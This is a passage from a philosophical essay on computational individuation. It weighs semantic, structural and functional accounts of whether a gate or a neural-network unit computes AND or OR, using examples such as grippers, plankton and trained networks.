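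Egan allows that patterns of activation in a network's hidden units can be vehicles if they help cause the network's ability and a theorist assigns contents to them. The first hidden unit of the XOR network could therefore have a real causal role even if nobody had decided what its activations were about. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, describes Egan's position as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism. Egan rejects fictionalism because vehicles have effects, which a fictional object couldn't have.

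Egan is also a realist about the function computed. On her view, a claim that the brain computes a particular function is a hypothesis about the brain, and it is wrong if no neural structure can compute that function. In *Explaining Representation*, she considers the philosopher Mohan Matthen's objection that neurons are too "jittery" to compute any precise function. She replies that pocket calculators are noisy too, and that every physical system computes a function only under idealization.

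Egan is less straightforwardly a realist about the numbers themselves. In 2014 she says that even mathematical content has a "pragmatic rationale", because theorists choose from functions they already understand. In the summary of her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, she sees little point in asking whether a structure really represents a particular vector. She thinks the mathematical description is justified because it captures the causal organization behind an ability. So she seems to be a realist about that organization, with the numbers as a way of describing it.

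### Peacocke and Matthen

Two philosophers have objected that Egan gives specific content too small a role. In 1994 Christopher Peacocke argued that computation without content would not suit what psychologists want to explain, such as how someone comes to see that one surface is farther away than another. Seeing this is a state with content, but a formal theory explains only how one formal state leads to another. Peacocke therefore proposed that computations work on contents themselves.

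Egan replies that the formal theory explains how the mechanism produces its output, and that in a normal environment this output correlates with depth. Interpreting the output as representing depth lets us see that the mechanism is part of vision. She rejects the assumption that only states with content can explain a state with content. If content is part of the natural world, she argues, we should hope to explain it in terms of something other than content.

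At this point Egan still calls content "necessary" for explaining how a formal process amounts to seeing. By 2014 she says that the theory proper, including its facts about the environment, is strictly speaking sufficient to explain the organism's success. The later position gives content a smaller explanatory role, and it is harder to defend against Peacocke if we need to explain how the organism sees depth and not just how it acts successfully.

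Peacocke (1999) replies in *Computation as Involving Content* that only explanations that involve content can answer certain "how" questions and support claims about what would have happened if the contents had been different. He also thinks that only these explanations are general enough for psychology. Egan claims that her own approach is more general, because one formal description can cover a mechanism in any environment. They may both be right, about different generalizations. A formal description can cover an eye and an ear that use the same filter, while a description in terms of content could cover two animals that see depth by different computations.

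Peacocke extends his argument to Turing machines, saying that a purely formal description does not determine content. Egan can accept this for numerical content, since she now assigns mathematical content as part of the theory. But she must then explain what justifies assigning one set of numbers rather than another.

Matthen, in *Representationalism Defended*, accepts Egan's distinction between mathematical and specific content but thinks specific content is explanatory. He begins with a cell in the retina that fires faster when the centre of its receptive field is bright and the surroundings are dark. As an edge passes over the cell, the cell's firing rate rises above or falls below normal, depending on which side of the centre the edge is on. We can describe this response mathematically, with values of −1, 0 and 1, without saying that the cell represents an edge.

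Suppose that later stages of vision compute some mathematical result, C, when a person looks at a sphere. A clever lighting effect could also produce C. People cup their hands to pick up whatever produces C, and expect it to roll if it is on a slope. They learned that spheres roll, not that things that look like spheres roll, and they can tell a sphere from a lighting effect by touch. Matthen concludes that they expect the object to roll because they take it to be a sphere, so the content "sphere" explains the expectation and is not just a scientist's comment on C.

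In her published reply, Egan agrees that scientists must study the environment to find out what a system computes, but denies that the environment therefore individuates the system. She also argues that conscious experience can have content even if the unconscious states that produce it do not have content essentially. In the case of the sphere, she could say that C activates the same stored information as touching a sphere does, and that this causes the expectation. Matthen can answer that taking something to be a sphere consists in activating this information. His example does show that the mathematical result alone cannot explain the expectation, because we also need to know how C connects with the rest of the person's mind. They disagree about whether that connection is content or just more causal organization.

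### Where AND and OR come in

For gate G, the realization function sorts voltages into high and low. The choice between AND and OR arises at the next step, with the interpretation function, because the vehicles are the same on either reading. (Shagrir's gates with three voltage ranges raise a separate problem one step earlier, because they admit more than one realization function.)

Egan's definition does not determine whether G computes AND or OR. Under this definition, a system adds if some mapping matches its states to numbers and their sums. If the same condition applies to other functions, G computes both. By the same reasoning, the adder also multiplies, as does the box with continuously varying voltages.

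In her earlier papers, Egan treats extra interpretations as harmless. It wouldn't matter if we could also interpret a visual system as calculating the batting averages of the New York Mets, as long as some interpretation showed how it sees. This is a good answer if the interpretations are only glosses. But AND and OR are different mathematical functions, and on her later view the function belongs to the theory proper. Her account therefore works only if theorists can justify their choice of interpretation function without relying on specific content. Otherwise, the gloss would help determine part of the theory itself.

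In a related objection, Rescorla argues that describing a device by a mathematical function depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Egan compares this objection to thinking that a device that adds must represent numbers in base ten. She is right that neither the base nor the unit matters to an adder. Multiplying every number by ten turns 2 + 3 = 5 into 20 + 30 = 50, which is still addition. But replacing each number n with 2^n turns addition into multiplication.

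The same relabelling would change which function Marr's filter computes. The blur would multiply values instead of adding them, and zero-crossings would become places where the output crosses 1, but the filter would find the same edges. Theorists have a reason to prefer the Laplacian of a Gaussian, since it is a function they already use and the alternative is not. They have no such reason to choose between AND and OR for G, since both are familiar and both capture its causal organization.

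The ecological component might help. When G is part of a gripper, its high voltages may correlate with pressure, whatever we take them to represent. Egan can appeal to this correlation without leaving the theory proper, as she does with other causal facts in her reply to Shagrir. But the correlation is with pressure, not with truth values, so she still has to explain why pressure, rather than its absence, should count as 1.

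## The reply that only structure counts

On the structural view, gate G performs a single computation, and "AND" and "OR" are two descriptions of it. Swapping the labels changes only the description. If the choice of labels is not part of the computation, nobody has to explain why pressure should count as 1.

Shagrir names several philosophers who deny that computational theories include the interpretation function, Egan's term for the labelling. Besides Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo, they include Piccinini, in his 2020 book *Neurocognitive Mechanisms*, and C. Klein, in *Computational Individuation: Isomorphism, Not Indeterminacy*, which Shagrir lists as forthcoming. An isomorphism is a one-to-one match between two structures that preserves the relations within them. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout gives an isomorphism between the truth tables of AND and OR, so anyone who counts isomorphic structures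 as the same will find only one structure in G.

Piccinini holds that relabelling depends only on the observer and changes nothing about how a system works. This is clearly true of G's voltages. A structuralist can say the same about Rescorla's machines R10 and R13, which turn the same numerals into the same numerals, and add that two societies use one computation to calculate with different numbers. Shagrir and Rescorla agree that relabelling doesn't change how a device works, but they think there is more to its computation than how it works. So structuralists still need to show that computational explanations lose nothing important without the labels.

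### Digits that are not yet 0 or 1

Dewhurst builds on Piccinini's account, in which computing mechanisms are made up of digits and processors. Digits are discrete physical states, and processors are components that turn strings of digits into other strings of digits. Each helps define the other, since two digits are of different types when processors treat them differently. In Sprevak's gate, the digits are 0 volts and 5 volts, and neither yet counts as a 0 or a 1.

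This is enough to distinguish the gate from its mirror image. Dewhurst imagines connecting both to the same two inputs.

| Inputs | Output of Sprevak's gate | Output of its mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| both at 0 V | 0 V | 0 V |
| one at 0 V, one at 5 V | 0 V | 5 V |
| both at 5 V | 5 V | 5 V |

We can call either gate the AND gate, and the other is then the OR gate. Dewhurst suggests we could also interpret the pair as adding two binary digits. This works if we count the 1s in the output, but not if we read the two outputs as a binary number, because 1 and 1 would then give 11, which is three. Counting works whichever voltage is 1, because the number of output wires at 5 volts always equals the number of input wires at 5 volts.

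Dewhurst thinks we can identify a device's computation before we know anything about its logic. A voltage means nothing by itself, and he finds it unsurprising that the logical function depends on context. He also sees an advantage in this view, because it lets a theory of content appeal to computation without the circularity Piccinini objects to.

He concedes that, in isolation, either gate could serve as an AND gate in some system, and that in this sense there is "perhaps no computational difference" between them. He claims only that we could tell them apart if they were in the same system. But questions about whether two devices perform the same computation usually concern devices in different systems.

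### What happens to equivalence

Only one of Shagrir's two adders responds to a third range of voltages, so views of this kind class the adders as computationally different. Shagrir objects that this undermines the notion of computational equivalence. Dewhurst accepts that two such adders are computationally different, because one has three types of digit, but he calls them algorithmically equivalent, because we can use them for the same mathematical operation.

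Dewhurst recognizes that his view could imply that no two devices perform the same computation, since no two are physically identical. One way to avoid this is to let experts decide which properties matter, so that voltage counts and temperature doesn't. He compares this with how cardiovascular specialists decide which differences between two people's arteries to ignore. The alternative is to accept the implication, which he admits might reduce the view to absurdity.

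Fresco and Miłkowski argue that structuralists need not choose between these. On their proposal, two devices are computationally equivalent if they process the same number of digits, have the same number of processing units, and preserve the same relations between input and output digits. A gate with voltage ranges of 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.6 to 1.0 is therefore equivalent to one whose ranges start 0.01 volts higher. It can also be equivalent to a gate that runs on water. Their example is the IBM 709 and the IBM 7090, which had the same circuit logic diagrams although one used vacuum tubes and the other transistors. To replace a transistor with a tube, an engineer would have to add components that convert the signals.

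The difficulty is comparing the relations between digits. To compare a hydraulic gate with an electrical one, we have to decide which water pressure corresponds to which voltage. If any one-to-one match will do, Sprevak's gate also matches its mirror image, because their tables agree in every row when 0 volts in each is paired with 5 volts in the other. The gates that engineers call AND and OR would then belong to the same computational kind.

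We could distinguish them by requiring high to match high, but this rule does not come from structure alone, and it does not help with Block's fed and hungry mice. Fresco and Miłkowski require the hydraulic gate's input-output relations to "correspond to conjunction", which already assumes a labelling. They also say that whether we take a gate as the AND gate depends at least partly on how the surrounding system uses it.

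On the structural view, the number of gates that count as the same depends on which relabellings make no difference. If labels have to change on every wire together, AND counts as the same as OR but not as NAND. If each wire can have its own convention, all eight functions in the family count as the same, including AND, OR and NAND. That is harder to accept, because engineers can build every truth function from NAND gates alone but not from AND and OR gates.

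Three grippers show what goes missing. Each closes in response to pressure on its left and right sides.

| Gripper | Voltage that signals pressure | Gate | Voltage that closes the gripper | When it closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 V | Sprevak's gate | 5 V | both sides feel pressure |
| B | 0 V | mirror image | 0 V | both sides feel pressure |
| C | 0 V | Sprevak's gate | 0 V | at least one side feels pressure |

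We would naturally say that the gates in A and B compute AND and the gate in C computes OR. Dewhurst's approach groups A with C, because they contain the same gate. If any match between voltages is enough, all three gates perform the same computation. Neither version groups A with B and leaves out C.

A structuralist can still explain every movement of the three grippers by citing the voltages and the wiring. A and B would be alike as grippers rather than as computers. But whether a gate computes conjunction would then depend only on how someone describes it, and would not be a fact about the gate. Shagrir thinks computational explanations need facts about which function a gate computes, since AND explains one arm's movements and OR explains another's. He adds that giving up these facts would undermine Egan's own approach, on which the function is part of the theory.

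### Are there really two digits?

Fiona Doherty argues in *Computational Individuation* that structuralists can't just accept this loss, because their view also implies that there is only one binary digit. She distinguishes physical states, such as 0 and 5 volts, from digits, which are what remains of those states when we ignore everything irrelevant to the computation. We assign truth values to the digits only after that. Her argument against a pure structuralist, who appeals only to structure, goes roughly as follows.

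1. If structure determined which state was the digit 0 and which was the digit 1, we could assign false to 0 and true to 1, and the gate's function would be determinate.
2. Structuralists accept that the gate's function is indeterminate, so structure does not determine which digit is which.
3. In some systems, the digits can trade places while the structure stays the same, so they have the same structural role.
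4. For a pure structuralist, a digit is nothing more than its structural role, so these digits are identical.
5. Then 0 and 1 are the same digit, and binary computation is impossible.

Doherty proves the third step for a system that contains NOT, AND and OR. She uses the function f(x) = NOT x, which swaps the two digits. By the rule for duals, the swap leaves NOT unchanged and exchanges AND and OR, so the system contains the same three operations as before. Mathematicians call a structure-preserving map from a system to itself an automorphism. Critics of structuralism in mathematics use automorphisms in the same way. Exchanging i and −i, the two square roots of −1, throughout the complex numbers preserves all sums and products. The critics argue that if a number were only a position in a structure, i and −i would have to be the same number.

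The proof doesn't work for every system. If a system contains AND but not OR, swapping the digits turns AND into OR, which the system lacks. Doherty calls a system rigid if it lacks the kind of swap the proof needs. She replies that even one non-rigid system is a problem for structuralists, unless they have an independent reason to say that only rigid systems compute.

That reply is fair, but it weakens the link she draws between the two problems. In gate G on its own, the two states have different roles, because the output is high only when both inputs are high, but low when either input is low. So structure distinguishes the digits in G, although it doesn't determine which of them to call 1. In an inverter, each state turns into the other, so their roles are exactly alike, yet the inverter computes NOT whichever state we call 1, provided that the same convention applies to both wires. Distinguishable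 digits are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a gate to have a determinate function. Someone who accepts that G is indeterminate between AND and OR need not say that it has only one digit.

Structuralists still need an answer for the inverter and for Doherty's larger system. Doherty thinks Dewhurst has one, because 0 volts and 5 volts are different physical states whatever their roles. But this answer makes computation depend on the medium, so a hydraulic gate and an electrical gate can't perform the same computation.

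Coelho Mollo tries to avoid that consequence by identifying digits with classes of states to which a device responds uniformly. If one device has classes of 0 to 4 and 5 to 10 volts and another has 0 to 5 and 6 to 10, the devices are equivalent as long as their classes have the same roles. Doherty objects that the two classes within one device can also exchange roles, so Coelho Mollo would have to count them as one class. Her objection works only if the device belongs to a system that also contains its mirror image. If the device is a single AND gate, exchanging the classes produces the mirror image's table instead of the gate's own.

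### An answer from Hilbert

Bowker (2022), in *Introducing new work on indeterminacy and underdetermination*, summarizes an answer that Doherty has since worked out with Dewhurst. They reject the principle, usually credited to Leibniz, that things with all the same properties are the same thing. Without this principle, two digits can have identical structural roles and still be different digits.

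Doherty and Dewhurst look to the mathematician David Hilbert for a reason to reject the principle beyond its inconvenience. Hilbert thought that consistency is enough for existence in mathematics. If consistent axioms describe a structure with two positions, those positions exist, even if nothing in the structure tells them apart. The complex numbers contain two square roots of −1, for example, and it doesn't matter which of them we call i. Similarly, a consistent model of binary computation has two digits, and a physical system can realize it even if nothing makes one of the system's states the real 0.

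This reply answers the charge that there is only one digit. The number of positions in a structure is part of the structure. In an inverter, each state produces a different state, which would be impossible if there were only one state. So a structuralist who counts this relation as part of the structure has a structural reason to say that there are two digits, without having to say which is which.

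The answer works less well for AND and OR. If a system contains both Sprevak's gate and its mirror image, calling one AND makes the other OR, and a structuralist can say that the system needs two gates with opposite roles, whatever they are called. But a single gate has no partner to contrast with, so on this view there is nothing more to discover about it. An engineer who designs a chip can stipulate the labels, but a neuroscientist who asked whether some neurons compute AND or OR would be asking a question with no answer. That matters only if explanations like those of the grippers need an answer, and Hilbert's idea about mathematical existence has no bearing on whether they do.

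### One computation for each reading

Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, takes a position between the structuralists and their critics. He says that a device implements a computational model only relative to a labelling scheme, made up of a grouping and an assignment of mathematical values. The scheme is therefore a way of interpreting the device. A gate computes a function only under a scheme, but once the scheme is fixed, an experimenter can measure voltages to discover the one function it computes.

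He compares this with an example from Gottlob Frege. If someone hands us a pile of playing cards and asks how many there are, we can't answer until we know whether to count cards or decks, since there may be fifty-two cards and one deck. This doesn't make counting arbitrary, because we can specify in the question what to count. In the same way, he argues, we can choose a scheme based on the purposes of an investigation.

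Curtis-Trudel doubts that there is an informative general answer to what fixes the scheme, but he describes what guides the choice in practice. Engineers design modern chips to have two stable states, typically one around 0 volts and one around 2 or 3 volts, so a scheme that groups voltages around those values makes the chip useful and reliable. In neuroscience, a good scheme has to fit an organism's behaviour and what biologists know about the structure of its brain.

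These are mainly reasons for choosing a grouping. Curtis-Trudel says that convention or convenience may settle the choice of labels where other reasons don't. Engineers usually assign 0 to the lower voltage, but some early electronic computers did the opposite. Researchers studying brains may choose a model partly because it is familiar, elegant or easy to use. So his account gives G a definite function relative to a labelling, but offers little reason to call either labelling correct.

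This also limits the comparison with cards. "Fifty-two cards" and "one deck" convey different information about the pile, since fifty-two cards need not form a complete deck. The AND and OR readings of G convey the same information, because anyone who knows one reading and its labels can work out the other. Choosing between them is more like choosing between metres and feet, which is roughly how Piccinini sees it.

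Curtis-Trudel allows both schemes based only on causes and schemes that take account of what states represent. He thinks they suit different explanations and are not rival theories of computation. Bowker welcomes the result that indeterminacy becomes an epistemic problem about scientific explanation rather than a metaphysical one about computation. But a slightly different form of Shagrir's question remains. If a scheme that assigns 1 to pressure explains a gripper better, we can ask which facts make it better and whether they are facts about content.

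### Does structure settle the grouping?

Shagrir objects that even if the labels don't matter, the voltages in his three-range gate can be grouped in more than one way. Dewhurst replies that we should not merge any of the ranges. The complete voltage table has three types of digit, and AND and OR appear only after someone decides to ignore a difference the gate responds to.

This suggests a rule that does not mention content: put two voltages in the same group only if the device never responds to them differently. The rule gives two groups for G and three for Shagrir's gate. In Shagrir's gate, low and middle inputs produce different outputs when the other input is low, and middle and high inputs produce different outputs when the other input is high.

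So structure can pick out a grouping, but only if we always prefer the finest one. If we instead merged as many ranges as we could without merging all three, middle could join either low or high. Both groupings give a consistent table, so the rule wouldn't choose between them. The gate's structure includes all these groupings and gives us no reason to prefer the finest. Dewhurst's preference for the finest grouping also causes his trouble with equivalence.

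The rule is harder to apply to devices that vary continuously. If a gate's output rises by a tiny amount whenever an input does, the finest grouping has a separate type for every voltage. To limit the number of types, Dewhurst counts only the properties that a device's processors can detect, but such a processor detects every difference. Someone would have to decide which differences were too small to matter.

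### The threshold unit and the hidden unit

The threshold unit with a bias of −1.5 is on only when both inputs are on. If further training raises the bias to −0.5, the unit is on when at least one input is on, so its output changes for two of the four input combinations. Most people would say that training has turned an AND unit into an OR unit.

However, if any one-to-one match between states is enough to make two computations the same, the unit's computation has not changed, because "off" now has the role that "on" had before. Dewhurst can say that it has changed, since he distinguishes digits by their physical properties. But an activation is a number in a program, and its physical form depends on the chip. If a second chip stores an activation of 1 in a different physical form, the same network might perform a different computation on that chip, unless experts decide to ignore the difference.

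The first hidden unit of the textbook XOR network has activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2. The finest grouping has three types, for zero, one and two active inputs. This answer is definite, and it explains why the unit can seem to compute OR, AND or XOR, each of which merges two of the three types. But the grouping does not make the unit an adder, because the numbers 0, 1 and 2 are also labels.

The answer is less useful for the version of the unit with weights of 1.3 and 1, whose activations are 0, 1, 1.3 and 2.3. The finest grouping has four types, one for each combination of inputs. A unit with weights of 5 and 2 and a bias of 1 also has four different activations, 1, 3, 6 and 8. If only the pattern of sameness and difference counts, these two units perform the same computation, as does every other unit that responds differently to all four combinations. Training rarely produces exact ties between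 positive activations, so a great many trained units would count as performing the same computation.

A structuralist could count the relative spacing between activations as part of the structure, because later units add activations together. Multiplying the activations 0, 1, 1 and 2 by ten would then leave the computation unchanged, and the equal steps between them would favour describing the unit as adding its inputs. But changing one weight from 1 to 1.3 alters the spacing, so on this view it would also change the computation, even though the network as a whole can still compute XOR.

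## The reply that use and purpose decide, not content

Grippers A and B both close when there is pressure on both sides, a similarity that a purely structural description of their gates leaves out. But we can describe this closing without saying what any voltage is about. Several philosophers therefore hold that a circuit's surroundings help to determine which function it computes, while content does not. They appeal to the circuit's wide function, the job it does in a larger system. They differ mainly over how far beyond the circuit we need to look.

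### How far outside the circuit to look

Piccinini looks the least far beyond the system itself. According to Shagrir, Piccinini thinks it can be enough to know how the system interacts with its immediate surroundings, such as a laptop's keyboard and display, or a nervous system's sensory receptors and muscle fibres. Piccinini also appeals to teleological functions, which are what a component ought to do, not just what it does. In his view, a component has such a function if it makes a stable contribution to a goal, such as an organism's survival or a designer's purpose.

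In the grippers, we can determine which function each gate computes without looking beyond the motor. Suppose we assign 1 to whichever output voltage closes the gripper, and to whichever input voltage tends to make it close. Then the gates in A and B compute AND, and the gate in C computes OR. This rule gives the classification that the structural view couldn't provide, without mentioning what any voltage represents.

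The rule assumes that the gripper's job is to close. A gripper that closes when both sides register pressure also opens when at least one side doesn't. If someone had built gripper A as an emergency release, whose job was to open, the same rule would make its gate compute OR. So a purpose can give a reason to choose one labelling when the physical table gives none. But giving the label 1 to the state that gets the job done is still a convention, and Piccinini doesn't use purposes in this way.

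He is more concerned with grouping, and holds that computing systems usually perform their maximal task, the one that uses every distinction they can make. Shagrir's gate with three voltage ranges would therefore compute a three-valued function. Fresco and colleagues, in their paper on teleofunction, doubt that this is generally true. The arithmetic unit of a computer chip has extra inputs for choosing among its operations, so in many contexts it doesn't perform its maximal task. Evolution doesn't guarantee economical designs either.

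Fresco and Miłkowski look to the larger system that contains the circuit to settle which function it computes. They allow that the way this system uses a gate's digits might count as a minimal kind of semantics, but they call it "internalised and innocuous", because it doesn't require any state to stand for something outside the machine. They also concede that two equivalent gates may each still be usable as AND or OR.

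Miłkowski is more hopeful about the labels in a comment on Tucker's *Miscomputing Individualistically*. He suggests that if a gate belongs to a large circuit, its connections may indicate that it is an OR gate. For example, a NOT gate and an OR gate together give "if x then y", which makes sense of what other gates do. But if we swap 0 and 1 throughout the circuit, the same two gates compute "NOT x AND y", and every other gate changes to match. The connections can't rule out this second description. At most, one description of the whole circuit may be simpler, as "x + y" is simpler than "x + y + 1" for the circuit that adds two binary digits.

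In 2021 Nir Fresco proposed a "long-arm" strategy, in which the inputs and outputs of a computation can be things outside the body. He imagines two species of rodent with roughly the same brain component. One input is a hormone that rises with hunger, the other comes from the visual system when food seems to be in sight, and the output starts a search for food. A hopping mouse does best to search only when it is hungry and sees food, so in the mouse the component computes AND. A golden hamster can store food in its cheek pouches, so it searches if either condition holds, and in the hamster the component computes OR.

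This is less like gate G than it seems. When they see no food, a hungry mouse stays where it is and a hungry hamster sets off, so the two animals must differ physically. If the difference is in the component, the two species' components have different physical tables. If it is in what the component connects to, we may not have to look outside the body.

### Plankton with two purposes

Fresco and colleagues avoid this difficulty by imagining a plankton in which one system serves two purposes. The plankton has two light receptors, and each responds differently to darkness, dim light and bright light. It drifts if both receptors are in the dark, swims upwards if both receive bright light, and moves sideways otherwise.

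| Light at the two receptors, in either order | Movement | Heads for food near the surface? | Moves away from competitors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| dark, dark | drifts | no | no |
| dark, dim | sideways | no | yes |
| dark, bright | sideways | no | yes |
| dim, dim | sideways | no | yes |
| dim, bright | sideways | no | yes |
| bright, bright | upwards | yes | yes |

When the plankton searches for food near the surface, only upward swimming matters. Moving sideways is just random exploration. We therefore group sideways movement with drifting, and dim light with darkness. If bright light and upward movement count as 1, the system computes AND.

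When the plankton is competing for food with many nearby members of its own species, any active movement helps it get away from them. We then group sideways movement with upward movement, and dim light with bright light. If light and active movement count as 1, the system computes OR.

The receptors and fins behave the same way in both situations, so Piccinini's nearby facts don't distinguish the two. Fresco and colleagues appeal instead to what the movements achieve in the water. They use a historical notion of function, on which a trait's functions are the effects that help explain why it exists. For example, animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they make a thumping noise. Some functions are more distant than others, as when a heart contracts, which moves blood, which delivers oxygen. Fresco and colleagues start with the nearest functions and consider more distant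 ones only if the nearer ones don't determine which computation is performed.

The philosopher Justin Garson argues that only a trait's nearest effect is its function. Fresco and colleagues reply that biologists don't restrict functions in this way. The pancreas secretes insulin, which regulates blood glucose and so prevents it from rising too high. All three effects help explain why animals have a pancreas.

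Another objection is that we may not need to look outside the plankton. Suppose the visual system feeds into a component that responds only to the signal for upward movement. That component uses the visual system as an AND gate. A component that responded to the signals for both sideways and upward movement would use it as an OR gate. Fresco and colleagues agree that the later component settles which function the visual system computes, if it is clear what the later component computes. If the later component could be computing either XOR or XNOR, they think we may still have to look outside the plankton. If the plankton has both the component that uses the visual system as an AND gate and the one that uses it as an OR gate, the visual system can compute both AND and OR.

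They accept that computation then depends on context. Suppose half of the plankton move to another continent, where the later component still helps them survive but no longer responds to the visual system's output. The visual system computes AND in the old environment and nothing in the new one, although its structure is the same.

They also accept an odd consequence of relying on history. A new component that springs into existence in one plankton could be physically identical to one that evolved in another. If the new component uses the visual system as an OR gate, computing OR is not yet a function of that visual system, because natural selection has not yet favoured this use. It can become one if the component goes on helping the animal.

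The case depends on some natural way of sorting movements into drifting, sideways and upwards. Fresco and colleagues say in a footnote that they are assuming this, and they leave open what determines the sorting. They use purposes to merge the three types into two, but they don't show how purposes produce the three types.

### Is this content under another name?

According to teleosemantics, a family of theories of representation, functions like these determine what a state represents. If the visual system has the function of getting the plankton to food near the surface, perhaps its response to bright light represents food. Appealing to function may therefore bring in content. Dewhurst has raised this worry about Piccinini's account, and it is more pressing for Fresco and colleagues' account, which appeals to more distant functions.

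They reply that having a function isn't enough for representation, since hearts, wings and legs have functions but don't represent anything. Most teleosemantic theories add a condition. For Kim Sterelny, an organism must track the same thing by several cues, and for Peter Schulte, it must have mechanisms that keep a perception stable while the stimulus varies, as when an object looks the same size at different distances. Other theories require one part of the system to send signals that another part uses. The plankton's two light receptors may not meet Sterelny's or Schulte's condition.

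The reply is weaker against the last kind of theory, because Fresco and colleagues themselves appeal to later components that use the visual system's output. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) grants that we can identify biological functions without first interpreting anything as a representation. But it argues that if selection favours a state because it guides behaviour, the state already belongs to an organization that uses it, and that organizations of this kind use content. If so, content may be present wherever there is a function of this sort.

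But two things can occur together when only one of them explains the result. We can explain why the plankton's system computes AND by saying that upward movement brought its ancestors to food, which helped them reproduce. In this explanation, food is something that plankton reach and eat, not something that a state is about. Content would matter if we wanted to say that the plankton was mistaken. If it swims towards a bright lamp and finds no food, a teleosemantic theory might imply that it misrepresented the lamp. We don't need that claim to work out which function its system computes.

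Shagrir argues that functional facts support the semantic view even if they always pick out the same computation as content does. In his view, they would then only explain content in non-semantic terms, and content would still individuate the computation. But this doesn't follow. The two could pick out the same computation because content depends on function, in which case function would individuate the computation.

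He also doubts that functional facts are enough to settle which function a circuit computes. If we connect his three-range gate to a robot arm, we have to sort the arm's movements just as we sorted the voltages. The gate computes AND if a small movement counts as no movement, and OR if it counts as movement. Looking at what the arm reaches raises the same problem. If a large movement reaches an apple and a small one reaches a small apple, we have to decide whether small apples count. He thinks content offers a simple way out of this regress, because the gate's states can be about apples or about oranges.

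However, Shagrir's rule has the same trouble with contents, since we would have to decide whether small and large apples count as the same content. Fresco and colleagues at least have a reason to stop at a particular division, since some effects contributed to survival and others didn't. That gives a definite answer if small apples, say, never provided enough energy to be worth the effort of reaching them, but a less clear one if they sometimes did.

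Finally, Shagrir describes a case where function and content conflict. The gate's low output represents an apple, and its middle and high outputs both represent an orange. Only the high output moves the arm. The movements suggest that the gate computes AND, but to explain how it sorts apples from oranges, we would say it computes OR. Since scientists give computational explanations of tasks like sorting, he concludes that content takes priority over function.

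The case assumes that the middle output represents an orange, even though it affects the arm in the same way as the output that represents an apple. A defender of wide functions can ask why it represents an orange. If another part of the device responds in the same way to the middle and high outputs, the gate has a second use, and it computes AND for the arm and OR for the other part. If nothing in the device or its history groups these two outputs together, it is hard to see why they should have the same content. A designer's intention could give them the same content, but it could also give the gate the purpose of sorting fruit.

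### Computing the wrong thing

Tucker opposes both Shagrir and Piccinini. He argues that the computation a system performs depends only on its internal structure, a view he calls computational individualism, and that this view makes miscomputation easier to explain. For Tucker, a system miscomputes only if it computes one thing when it should have computed another. A machine with a dead battery isn't miscomputing, because it isn't computing at all.

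So a theory needs separate accounts of what a system computes and what it should compute, and it must allow the two to differ. In Tucker's account, factors inside the system determine what it computes, but outside factors, such as a designer's intentions or the system's evolutionary history, can determine what it should compute. If an engineer means to build a device that distinguishes three voltage ranges but builds one that distinguishes only two, the device computes a different function from the one it should compute.

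He thinks such mistakes are harder to allow for if purpose fixes the computation itself. Suppose three devices share a purpose that requires an output of at most 5 volts for a certain input. The first gives 5 volts, the second gives 9, and the third is too broken to give any output. If their purpose determined what they computed, all three would compute the same function, which is absurd.

Piccinini replied that purpose determines only how to group the voltages. We then observe which outputs the device produces. In Tucker's example, voltages up to 5 count as 0 and higher ones as 1, and the device should turn the inputs 0, 1 into the outputs 1, 1, 0. But the device is damaged, and when it receives 3 and 7 volts, it produces 3, 3 and 3 volts. On Piccinini's proposal, it has computed 0, 0, 0 from 0, 1, so it has miscomputed.

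Tucker objects that the device may be stuck at 3 volts whatever its inputs are. In that case it isn't computing, so it isn't miscomputing either. The objection shows that the proposal is incomplete, but an obvious repair is to require that the inputs still affect the outputs. Tucker would say that his own view is simpler, since it treats working and broken devices alike.

This simplicity has drawbacks. In *How to Explain Miscomputation* (2018), Tucker says that a system's functional structure doesn't determine whether it is an AND gate or an OR gate, and calls this "a feature, not a bug". If Sprevak's gate breaks and starts to behave like its mirror image, Tucker can say that its output is high when it should be low, but he can't say that it computes OR when it should compute AND, except as a convention. His view may also imply that solar systems compute, because it doesn't require a computing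 system to have a purpose. At the end of the paper, he introduces a modified view that seems to avoid this.

Other philosophers draw different lessons from miscomputation. *The Importance of Miscomputation* argues that it counts against the semantic view, because a system can compute correctly with false representations, or miscompute and arrive at a true one. Colombo (2018), in *Miscomputation in Computational Psychiatry*, argues instead that psychiatry needs a notion of miscomputation that takes account of content. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, holds that apparent miscomputations are only hardware problems or programming errors, so theories of computation needn't explain miscomputation as a distinct kind of failure.

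### Later units, training and token tables

In a trained network, the fact that decides which function a circuit computes could be how later units use an activation, what training rewarded, or which pieces of text the network's inputs and outputs correspond to. A language model's token table pairs each token's number with a piece of text.

| Possible deciding fact | Does it settle the grouping? | Does it settle the labels? | Can we describe it without content? |
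|---|---|---|---|
| Later units | yes, if they have sharp thresholds, but separately for each unit | no | yes |
| Training objective | often for the outputs, not for hidden units | no | yes |
| Token table | only for pieces of text | only if the text already has a meaning or a use | yes, but perhaps not what the text means |

Later units work like the later components in the plankton. Two later units can divide the activations of the XOR network's first hidden unit at different points without conflict on Fresco and colleagues' approach, because the hidden unit can compute OR for one and AND for the other. A Tucker-style individualist would say that the hidden unit distinguishes three activations and that the merging happens in the later units. In one of Tucker's examples, a part with three voltage ranges feeds into a part that distinguishes only two, and he sees no reason to say that the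 first part computes with only two digits.

Later units don't determine a hidden unit's labels, because their own states can be relabelled too. We could apply the rule for the grippers and assign 1 to whichever state of a hidden unit helps to produce an output of 1. In the XOR network, the second hidden unit has an outgoing weight of −2, so its silent state would be labelled 1 and it would compute NAND, although most people would say that it computes AND. If it also fed into another output through a positive weight, it would compute AND for that output under the same rule.

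The training objective is a more natural candidate for a purpose. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares training to natural selection and says that the function of a set of weights depends on its role in reducing training error. Unlike evolution, which selects among many organisms, training usually adjusts a single network, but some theories of function also count trial-and-error learning as selection. However, training sets targets only for the final outputs, so it can settle how to group those outputs but not how to group the activations of hidden units.

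Training can't determine whether the four-token network adds or multiplies. Suppose one researcher labels the tokens so that the correct answers are sums, and another labels them so that the same answers are products. Given the inputs B and C, both reward the output D. If both start from the same random weights and present the examples in the same order, every error and adjustment will be the same, and so will the final weights. The researchers had different purposes, but only because they were thinking about different operations. Appealing to their purposes therefore relies on the content of their thoughts, if not on the content of the network's states.

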